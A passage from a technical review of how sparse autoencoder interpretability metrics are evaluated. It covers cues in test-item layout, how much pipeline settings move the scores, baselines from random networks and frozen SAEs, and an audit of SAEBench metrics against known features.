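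Oikarinen and colleagues think this weakness explains an earlier result. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates in even the most confident explanations from Bills and colleagues' work, and little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the explanations implied.

Output neurons are easier to describe than most SAE latents because training ties each one to a named class. A metric that fails on output neurons is therefore unlikely to be reliable on latents, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will be.

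### What a high score establishes

When the test is sound, a high score shows that a verbal description can distinguish the text on which a latent fires from ordinary text. Polysemantic neurons are hard to describe this way. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents scored well above neurons, which is evidence that the latents are easier to describe.

Some latents are easy to describe because they respond only to which token is present. To find them, EleutherAI placed a token that activates a latent among 19 random tokens and checked whether the latent still fired. In early layers of GPT-2, a substantial share of latents did. An explanation that names the token would predict such a latent's activations almost perfectly, but the latent reveals little about what the model does with the token. Such latents may be one reason SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also score well.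 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which summarizes work by Bills and colleagues, reports that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but calls most of these neurons "not very interesting".

A latent can also score well and still miss many instances of its concept. Suppose a latent fires on only a fifth of harmful requests, and one passage in a thousand contains such a request. The explanation "harmful requests" fits every activating passage, and a test with 100 random non-activating passages will rarely include a request the latent misses. This is the same mismatch as in the "stop" example, but here the latent could be at fault instead of the explanation.

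Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent activates on text similar to its activating examples, which they call its sensitivity. Their method doesn't use explanations. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked for ten similar ones, and calculated the share of the new passages that also activated it. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

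To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, people who didn't know where the texts came from compared them with the originals. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. This suggests that the failures were mostly due to the latents rather than to poor imitation.

Most high-scoring latents responded to similar text, but Tian and colleagues had first excluded rare latents and those that stopped firing when the passage was shortened. This removed 79% of the latents they sampled, so the result may not hold for the excluded latents. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider, whereas interpretability scores generally rise with width. Feature absorption could contribute to the decline in sensitivity, since it leaves gaps in a general latent's firing.

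The score also doesn't account for duplicates. If ten latents fire on the same passages, each can receive the same high score, and the SAE's average score will be no lower than if they had detected ten different things.

Finally, the score doesn't show whether the model uses the latent, because the test only compares an explanation with when the latent fires and never changes the model's activations. A low score doesn't show that a latent is meaningless either. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, although its effect on the output is much easier to describe. Its detection score was therefore only 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

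### Scoring items without reading the explanation

A scorer might also score well without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined whether the layout of the test items reveals the answers. The main data came from Neuronpedia fuzzing tests for 500 random latents of a GPT-2 small SAE. The activating examples were 17-token passages cut around the latent's strongest activation, which fell on the middle token 91.3% of the time.

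Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models given the test. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, because non-activating examples had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. The result for the middle-token rule depends on where the software placed the marks in non-activating examples. If it placed them at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be clear. The counting rule does not depend on where the marks are.

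Other pipelines had different cues. The first three rows of the table give balanced accuracy, and the OpenAI row gives correlation.

| Test items | Cue | Best simple rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Middle token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current software, delphi | One position marked in every non-activating example | 0.978 | Not available |
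| OpenAI's simulation data | Most activating sequences listed first | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The Gemma row covers only 12 latents. In the last row, GPT-4 did not see the order of the sequences, so it could not have used that cue. SAEBench also centres its passages on the strongest activation, but it uses detection without marked tokens, so these marking rules don't apply.

Chen also derives limits on what such rules can achieve. For fuzzing, let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of marks on activating and non-activating examples. No rule that uses only the marks can exceed

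$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In delphi, one position is marked in every non-activating example but in only 4.3% of activating ones. This difference of 0.957 alone allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.978. If the two distributions are the same, the distance is 0 and every such rule scores exactly 0.5.

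For simulation, consider a rule that predicts 1 on the middle token and 0 elsewhere. If the latent fires only on middle tokens, the rule's correlation with the true activations is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tokens that are in the middle, and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the middle tokens' activations divided by their mean. Take 25 passages of 17 tokens, with the latent firing at strength 1 in the middle of 20 and silent in the other five. Then $\pi = 1/17$, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $r \approx 0.89$. Real latents vary in strength and also fire on neighbouring tokens, and on Neuronpedia's examples the rule averaged 0.73.

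The third limit is for rules that give every token in a sequence the same prediction. Their correlation can't exceed

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variation between sequence averages}}{\text{total variation}}}.$$

On OpenAI's data, $\eta$ averages 0.288, above GPT-4's score of 0.160. A scorer that only identifies which sequences activate a neuron, and not which tokens within them, could therefore beat GPT-4.

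To remove the position cue, Chen cut 64-token passages from web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and added random passages. The best rule based on a single position then scored 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, had a correlation of 0.331 over 49 latents with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The scores on this version of the test depend on what the explanations say. For fuzzing, Chen proposed drawing the marks on both kinds of example from the same distribution, but did not build such a test.

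These cues make absolute scores hard to interpret, but they may not have changed which latents scored highest. Jev scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the new ones, yet the rankings of latents on the two sets had a Spearman correlation of 0.73. In the few fuzzing items where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, language models rarely made the same mistake. It remains unclear whether the models used the number of marks.

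### How much the pipeline settings matter

Even when a scorer uses the explanation, the score may change with the test settings. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, typically with about 250 latents per experiment. They varied four settings one at a time: the source of the text, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. They also compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard L1 SAEs with these settings fixed.

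To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the same latent's score when a setting changes. A value near 1 means latents keep their scores, and values below 0.5 are treated as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. These are the results for Pythia-160M.

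| Setting varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Changing the text or the examples made a latent's score almost unpredictable. On both models, the ten latents with the highest simulation or detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Some differences between texts are expected, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia than on code. But scores also differed between two general collections of web text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation.

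Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, although it had agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. EleutherAI also found that its scorer failed badly on passages with the wrong tokens marked. Fuzzing scores may therefore reflect how a pipeline chooses which tokens to mark, as Chen's results also suggest.

The four settings together accounted for more of the variance in scores than the type of SAE did, on every metric and both models. For simulation on Pythia, which examples were drawn accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus, the source of the text accounted for 50% and the type of SAE for 11%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences in scores between papers may reflect the pipeline rather than the SAEs. They used only one scorer and one layer per model, and they describe the variance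 shares as approximate.

Noise from the draw of examples makes it unsafe to pick out the best latents from a single run, but much of it should cancel when a researcher compares whole SAEs by averaging over many latents. If redrawing the examples changed each latent's score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 250 latents would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. Averaging does not remove the effect of a change in the text, which can shift all the scores together. The mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four sources of text.

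Papers that use the same basic method often differ in several settings. *Group-SAE* (2024) follows Paulo and colleagues' pipeline but replaces Llama with Gemini, uses a different text corpus, and shows the explainer 10 activating and 10 random passages instead of 40 activating ones. Any of these changes could explain a difference between the two papers' scores.

Comparing SAEs within one paper avoids most of these problems, but the number of latents still matters. *Group-SAE* tested 64 latents per SAE. If we again assume noise of 0.3 per latent, the difference between two SAEs' average scores has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a gap of less than about 0.1 could easily come from the choice of examples.

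## Comparisons with random networks and random dictionaries

An interpretability score of 0.90 means little unless we know what score to expect when there is nothing learned to interpret. To measure this baseline, one group trained SAEs as usual on a language model with random weights, and another kept the trained language model but fixed parts of the SAE at random values.

The score in the random case is a null baseline, and the comparison with the ordinary score is a null test. Bayes' rule shows what such a test can establish. For a latent with a high score,

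$$\frac{P(\text{learned}\mid\text{high})}{P(\text{random}\mid\text{high})} = \frac{P(\text{high}\mid\text{learned})}{P(\text{high}\mid\text{random})}\times\frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{random})}.$$

Suppose 80% of latents score highly in the ordinary case and 70% do with a random network or dictionary. If a latent is equally likely to come from either case, a high score raises the odds that it came from the ordinary one to 8 to 7, a probability of 53%. If the two shares are equal, the odds don't change, so a high score on a metric that fails the null test in this way is no evidence of learning. The failure isn't evidence against learning either, because the SAE may have found real features that the metric doesn't distinguish from random ones.

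Passing a null test shows that the metric responds to learning, but the SAE may still have learned the wrong features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, the SAE with too low an L0 reconstructed the data better than the true dictionary did, although all its directions were wrong. That SAE would easily beat a random dictionary on reconstruction.

### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 latents per dimension and an L0 of 32. They compared every trained model with three random versions and a control:

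- The "step-0" version has the weights that the model really had before training.
- A re-randomised version replaces each weight matrix with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- A second re-randomised version does the same but keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network.
- The control keeps the trained model but replaces the embeddings with fresh noise each time a token occurs, so the same word never enters the network as the same vector.

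For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and scored the explanations by fuzzing. They report the scores as AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores showed the same pattern. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models, such as Pythia-70M, and narrowed as the models grew.

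Chen found that the layout of the marks can reveal the answers in some fuzzing tests. That cue is unlikely to explain the random networks' high scores, because the control scored near chance even though the cue was probably available there too.

The trained and random models were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. The re-randomised models resembled the trained ones more than the step-0 models did, perhaps because re-randomising kept the scale of the trained weights. Loss recovered can't be used in this comparison because a random network predicts text badly whether or not the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.

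The results held up when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million. SAE width doesn't seem to explain the trend with model size either, since changing it eightfold on Pythia-160M made little difference. Width could have mattered because it was tied to the number of dimensions, so the SAEs had 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. Only the wider ones could have had a separate latent for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary.

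In a more extreme test on Pythia-1B, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and an L0 of 4 had clearly worse explained variance and loss recovered than the standard SAE, but about the same interpretability scores. The average score was therefore insensitive both to a large change in the SAE and to randomising the model.

### Latents that respond to one token

The latents of trained and random models differ in a way that the interpretability score does not capture. Heap and colleagues list nine latents from the three random versions of Pythia-6.9B, and each fired on a single token in its three strongest examples. One fired on "trainers", another on "papers" and another on "tasks".

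The written explanations were not always as simple as the patterns that activated the latents. One latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its explanation described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

To measure how specific a latent is to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues used entropy. Let $p_v$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, across the passages used to write its explanation. The entropy is

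$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v .$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly over 20 tokens has an entropy of $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$.

In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The control had high entropy throughout, because its latents couldn't activate consistently on any token.

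High entropy alone is therefore not evidence that a feature is abstract. Plotting entropy against interpretability for individual latents is more informative. In random networks, latents that fired on more varied tokens tended to have worse explanations. Trained networks also had latents that fired on many different tokens but had good explanations, which suggests that those latents respond to a meaning those tokens share.

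Entropy can also underrate a learned feature. If a latent fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers, its entropy is 0, but the network has to use the context to tell that meaning from the financial one. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it doesn't measure abstractness directly.

### Where a random network's structure comes from

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for why SAEs find describable latents in random networks. The first is that the text already has sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose that an input is a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, most entries of $z$ are zero and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

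$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

The strengths in $z$ are unchanged, so the same features are active and only their directions differ. We can train an SAE to find the new directions in the same way. Real layers are not purely linear, but in a small example, a random network with a ReLU layer preserved the sparse structure.

The second explanation is that random layers create or strengthen sparse structure. To test it, Heap and colleagues passed artificial activations with 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions through a small random network, and did the same with Gaussian noise. Before the random network, SAEs could represent the artificial activations with much sparser latents than the noise at the same explained variance. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, and the outputs were fairly sparse for both. Word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a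 random network.

The experiments support both explanations, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in a full language model. The first explanation fits the interpretability scores better. Structure that random layers create from noise could improve reconstruction, but it would have no connection to words, and a written explanation can predict when a latent fires only if the firing is connected to words. All three random versions gave each token a consistent embedding, even when that embedding was random. The control removed this consistency, and it was the only version whose scores fell to near chance.

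On this account, the interpretability score can be accurate for a random network's latents. The network does represent which token it received, so "fires on 'papers'" can be a correct description of one of its latents. The error is treating such a description as evidence of something the network learned.

### Measures that separate trained and random networks

An earlier study did not find the similarity that Heap and colleagues reported. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token latents, such as ones for "span" and "file", but could not make sense of most of the others. Their interpretability scores distinguished the random model from the trained one.

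Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with the wider gap in their smallest models. The type of activation may also matter. Bricken and colleagues used the outputs of a layer of neurons, whereas Heap and colleagues used the residual stream. The residual stream carries each token's embedding forward directly, which makes single-token latents easy to find.

The board-game tests by Karvonen and colleagues also separated trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since useful concepts in chess needn't be rare the way words are. A simpler reason may be that a network must combine many moves to determine where most pieces are, and a latent that only detects tokens can't do this.

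The difference can also be large for methods other than SAEs. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features directly in the dimensions of a model's activations. It ran the same search on trained and random versions of three models and scored the results by AUROC.

| | Trained | Random | Random features scoring at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
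| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random scores are still above 0.5. The paper attributes this to similarities between the input embeddings that pass through the random layers, which is close to Heap and colleagues' first explanation. The experiment used one random seed, so it doesn't show how much the random scores vary.

Reproducibility is another candidate. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 could have high detection scores even though their latents did not recur across seeds, and they propose measuring recurrence alongside interpretability. The lack of recurrence seems at odds with the idea that the latents of random networks are mostly single tokens, because every run should be able to find the same tokens. One possible reason is that the SAEs had only 16,384 latents, while GPT-2 has about 50,000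 tokens, so different runs may have settled on different tokens or mixtures of them.

In the trained GPT-2, recurrence was also related to what the latents responded to. Gerasimov and colleagues compared latents that reappeared in at least 95% of other runs with those that reappeared in at most 5%. Among latents with reasonably good explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 11.3% of explanations for the first group and 38.9% for the second, while "phrase" appeared in 32.0% and 4.1%, respectively. In a test of 100 latents, GPT-5 identified a latent's group from its explanation alone with 88% accuracy. The explanations thus contained information about the latents that a detection score leaves out.

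Reproducibility scores need a null baseline too, and *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports each one against the value for random dictionaries.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised the SAE. Most of their results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

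- In the Frozen Decoder, the latents' decoder directions stay at their random starting values. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder directions stay random. The SAE learns only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

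All three are partly trained, so none is a completely random SAE. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Values are averages over three seeds, except the interpretability scores, which come from a single run.

| | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
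| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | About 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But the probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the RAVEL score from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and no single baseline reaches both. The Frozen Decoder is far behind the trained SAEs on RAVEL, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder has a larger deficit on probing than the Frozen Decoder does.

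The two fully frozen versions also reconstruct much worse than the trained SAE. JumpReLU SAEs show the same gap, with explained variances of 0.58 for the Frozen Decoder and about 0.60 for the Frozen Encoder, compared with 0.85 after full training.

Their significance tests support the same conclusion. Across two SAE types, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The other comparisons don't show that performance was equal, because each used only three seeds. For example, the difference of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder on probing was not significant. By a standard calculation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.08, so the trained SAE could still have a substantial advantage.

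### Matching each metric to the right baseline

Freezing a component gives a good null baseline only for metrics that depend on that component. The interpretability and probing metrics depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, so the Frozen Encoder is the more relevant comparison for them. The Frozen Decoder and the Soft-Frozen Decoder are weak null tests for these metrics because both have a trained encoder.

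On interpretability, the Frozen Encoder did much worse than the trained SAE. If about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 and the rest scored 0.7 or less, its average can't have been higher than

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79,$$

and was probably well below that. The trained SAE averaged 0.90. Average interpretability therefore does distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, at least here.

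Many latents with random encoder directions still had good explanations. Among the best latents of the frozen SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues found some for measurements and quantities and some for words expressing kindness. These explanations probably reflect structure in the trained language model's activations. If the model gives similar passages similar activations, a high threshold along almost any direction can pick out a group of related passages. A high score for a single latent is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned its direction in training.

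Probing is closer to failing the test. The Frozen Encoder scored 0.638 and the trained SAE scored 0.721, where guessing gives 0.50, so most of the trained SAE's margin over guessing does not depend on a learned encoder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the evaluator chooses the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, and some will correlate with it by chance. The Frozen Encoder's score is also close to the 65% that SAEBench reports for single entries of the activation vector, although the two experiments are not directly comparable.

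The gap was larger with five latents. The trained SAE scored 0.849, compared with 0.797 for the Frozen Decoder, 0.731 for the Frozen Encoder and 0.723 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. A one-latent metric may therefore understate what training adds.

RAVEL scores depend on both the encoder and the decoder. The raw scores understate the differences between the SAEs because an edit that does nothing already scores 0.5, since it fails to make the intended change but leaves every other fact alone. The trained SAE scores 0.220 above this baseline, the Frozen Encoder 0.141 and the Frozen Decoder 0.054, about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain.

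At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52. These close scores are not good evidence that random parts work as well as learned ones, because the comparison is informative only when the trained SAEs succeed at the task, and here they barely improved on doing nothing.

### The explained variance of a random dictionary

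Part of the Frozen Decoder's reconstruction requires no learning. The earlier formula for the explained variance of a random dictionary, $S/(S+1-m)$, also applies to language models because it doesn't depend on how the activations were produced.

Among 73,728 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the 160 closest to an input have an average squared cosine $m$ of about 0.0043 with it. These squared cosines have a sum $S$ of about 0.69, which gives an explained variance of about 0.41. For Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions and an SAE with 131,072 latents, the same calculation gives about 0.30.

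| | Calculated, with no training | BatchTopK Frozen Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.41 | 0.430 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.41 | 0.404 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.30 | 0.268 |

The right-hand column uses directions drawn uniformly at random. For the 0.570 figure in the main comparison, Korznikov and colleagues started instead from directions drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. Those directions tend to point where activations vary most, so they already contain information about the language model.

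By this calculation, random geometry produces an explained variance of 0.43 at this width and L0. The fully trained SAE scores 0.852, so explained variance clearly distinguishes it from the random baseline.

### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The closest overall matches on reconstruction, interpretability and RAVEL come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, so much depends on how little it can learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

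$$d_j = 0.8\, r_j + 0.6\, u_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the random starting direction and $u_j$ is a perpendicular direction that training can choose. The factor 0.6 is $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}$. The learned component can therefore be three-quarters as long as the random one.

Korznikov and colleagues varied the limit for the BatchTopK SAE. Their results can be compared with those of the Frozen Decoder with uniformly random directions, which has no learned component.

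| Minimum cosine with starting direction | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and RAVEL scores changed little as they tightened the limit from 0.80 to 0.95. Going from 0.95 to completely fixed directions has a larger effect. Explained variance falls from 0.691 to 0.430, and the RAVEL score loses most of its remaining gain over an edit that does nothing. Even a small learned component makes a large difference, so the Soft-Frozen Decoder's RAVEL score is not evidence that random directions are good enough for editing. Probing scores show no such trend, as expected,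 because probing doesn't use the decoder.

Several latents can also combine their learned components. Suppose that $n$ latents share the same $u$, have unrelated random parts and fire together with equal strength. The learned parts add up, while the random parts partly cancel. The cosine between their sum and $u$ is

$$\frac{0.6\,n}{\sqrt{0.36\,n^2 + 0.64\,n}} .$$

This is 0.60 for one latent, 0.83 for four and 0.95 for sixteen. An SAE with 160 active latents could write several directions accurately in this way, even though no single latent has the right direction. Nobody has shown that the Soft-Frozen Decoder does this, but the restriction allows it.

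Korznikov and colleagues argue that meaningful directions are out of reach. They calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match for an arbitrary feature, but not a partial one. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its own starting position. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the feature.

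Their argument still supports the important criticism that high scores on RAVEL and interpretability cannot establish that individual decoder directions are correct. To reach a cosine of 0.8 with a feature, the threshold that Korznikov and colleagues used for their artificial data, a soft-frozen direction would have to start with a cosine of at least $2 \times 0.8^2 - 1 = 0.28$. This is practically impossible by chance in this many dimensions, so the Soft-Frozen Decoder would recover essentially no arbitrary feature by that threshold. It nevertheless equals the trained SAE on RAVEL and nearly equals it on interpretability.

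Korznikov and colleagues tested this version because of an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE had already reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions had moved little. They suggest that SAEs may reduce their loss mainly by slightly adjusting random directions, without discovering new ones, but they do not claim to have confirmed this mechanism. The effect of the cosine limit is consistent with the idea that small adjustments are enough for good reconstruction, but it also shows that these adjustments contain much of what the decoder learns.

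### Replies and revised conclusions

The conclusions in both papers were first about SAEs and later about metrics. Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the title of the ICLR 2026 version refers to the interpretability metrics instead.

In their first abstract, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A summary posted with it described SAEs as "barely better than random baselines". In the revised abstract, they conclude that current metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and they add in the paper that this is not a verdict against SAEs as such.

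The evidence supports the revised conclusions better than the original ones. Heap and colleagues found a difference in token entropy between trained and random networks, so the similar interpretability scores can't mean that the SAEs found the same kinds of latents in both. Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAEs did better than the fully frozen ones on several metrics, so they had learned something that those baselines lacked.

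Researchers discussed the first version of Heap and colleagues' paper in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. The original poster compared the result to a well-known brain-imaging study that used a dead salmon to cast doubt on much of the field's research. Several commenters blamed the evaluation method. One argued that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, which would make the scores similar even if the latents were not. The same commenter claimed that an SAE trained on a random network would not find, for example, a latent that responds to a token's position. Heap and colleagues' later analysis of token entropy fits the first argument, but no systematic comparison supported the claim about positions.

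Another commenter worried that SAEs may learn features of the data rather than of the model. Neither null test settles this for a particular latent. An SAE on a trained network may have a latent for "papers" because the word is common in its training text, and an SAE on a random network could have the same latent. Only intervening on the latent could show whether the trained network uses it.

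## An audit of benchmark metrics against known features

A null baseline can show that a metric responds to training, but not that it rises when an SAE finds more of the true features. Testing this requires scoring the same SAEs on both the proxy metric and actual recovery. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin made this comparison for three SAEBench metrics (sparse probing, TPP and SCR) using artificial data. He also tested these three metrics, along with sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL, for noise and consistency on real language models.

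Chanin sets five requirements for a metric:

- It rises with the SAE's true quality wherever that quality is known.
- It does not systematically fall as the SAE trains.
- It gives the same SAE the same score when only the evaluation's random seed changes.
- It separates SAEs by clearly more than its own fluctuation between training checkpoints.
- It ranks SAEs the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

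No single set of SAEs can test all of these requirements. SAEs trained on artificial data test the first, repeated evaluations of one finished SAE test the third, and SAEs saved at many points during training test the rest.

### Turning known features into benchmark tasks

For the first test, Chanin used the 35 SynthSAEBench SAEs whose MCC and latent F1 had favoured different L0 values. Each has 4,096 latents, so he treated the 4,096 most common features as the ones these SAEs could be expected to learn. Those features are called "covered" here, and the rest "uncovered".

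Each probing task is to detect whether a given feature, or some combination of two or three features, is firing. The combinations stand in for human concepts that don't match a single feature. For example, a model might represent "the letter L" as two features, one for the capital and one for the lower case. TPP uses groups of four sibling features from the hierarchy in place of professions. SCR uses pairs of features from different trees in place of profession and gender, because such features can fire together.

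Tasks on uncovered features, those the SAE has no latent for, serve as negative controls. Recovering the covered features well should not particularly help an SAE on these tasks, so scores on them should not correlate with recovery. SCR has no such control because uncovered features fire together too rarely.

Chanin also built an oracle from the covered features. Its decoder uses the features' exact directions, and its latents always take the correct values, so its MCC and F1 are both 1.

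The table gives Spearman correlations among the 35 trained SAEs. The usual settings are 16 latents for probing in this test and 10 removed latents for TPP and SCR. A metric counts as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1.

| Task | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single covered features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 | 0.31 / 0.46 / −0.22 |
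| Probing, combinations of covered features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.48 / 0.68 / 0.87 | 0.47 / 0.37 / 0.51 |
| Probing, single uncovered features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.01 / 0.23 / 0.19 | −0.35 / −0.58 / −0.37 |
| Probing, combinations of uncovered features | 1 / 4 / 16 | −0.29 / −0.41 / −0.22 | −0.25 / −0.53 / −0.53 |
| TPP, covered features | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 | −0.69 / −0.57 / −0.49 |
| TPP, uncovered features | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.42 / 0.75 / 0.71 | −0.03 / 0.36 / 0.25 |
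| SCR, covered features | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 | 0.41 / −0.34 / −0.42 |

With 35 SAEs, a correlation within about ±0.33 is compatible with no relationship. Some of the less common settings used only 15 of the SAEs, which widens that range to about ±0.52.

### Sparse probing tracks MCC but saturates

Sparse probing did best. At the usual setting, its correlation with MCC was 0.49 for single covered features, 0.87 for combinations, and close to zero for uncovered features.

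It tracked F1 less well. Chanin points out that the probe learns its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires too often keeps its score if its false firings are weak. The test also uses equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which hides false firings on rare features, as it does in detection scoring.

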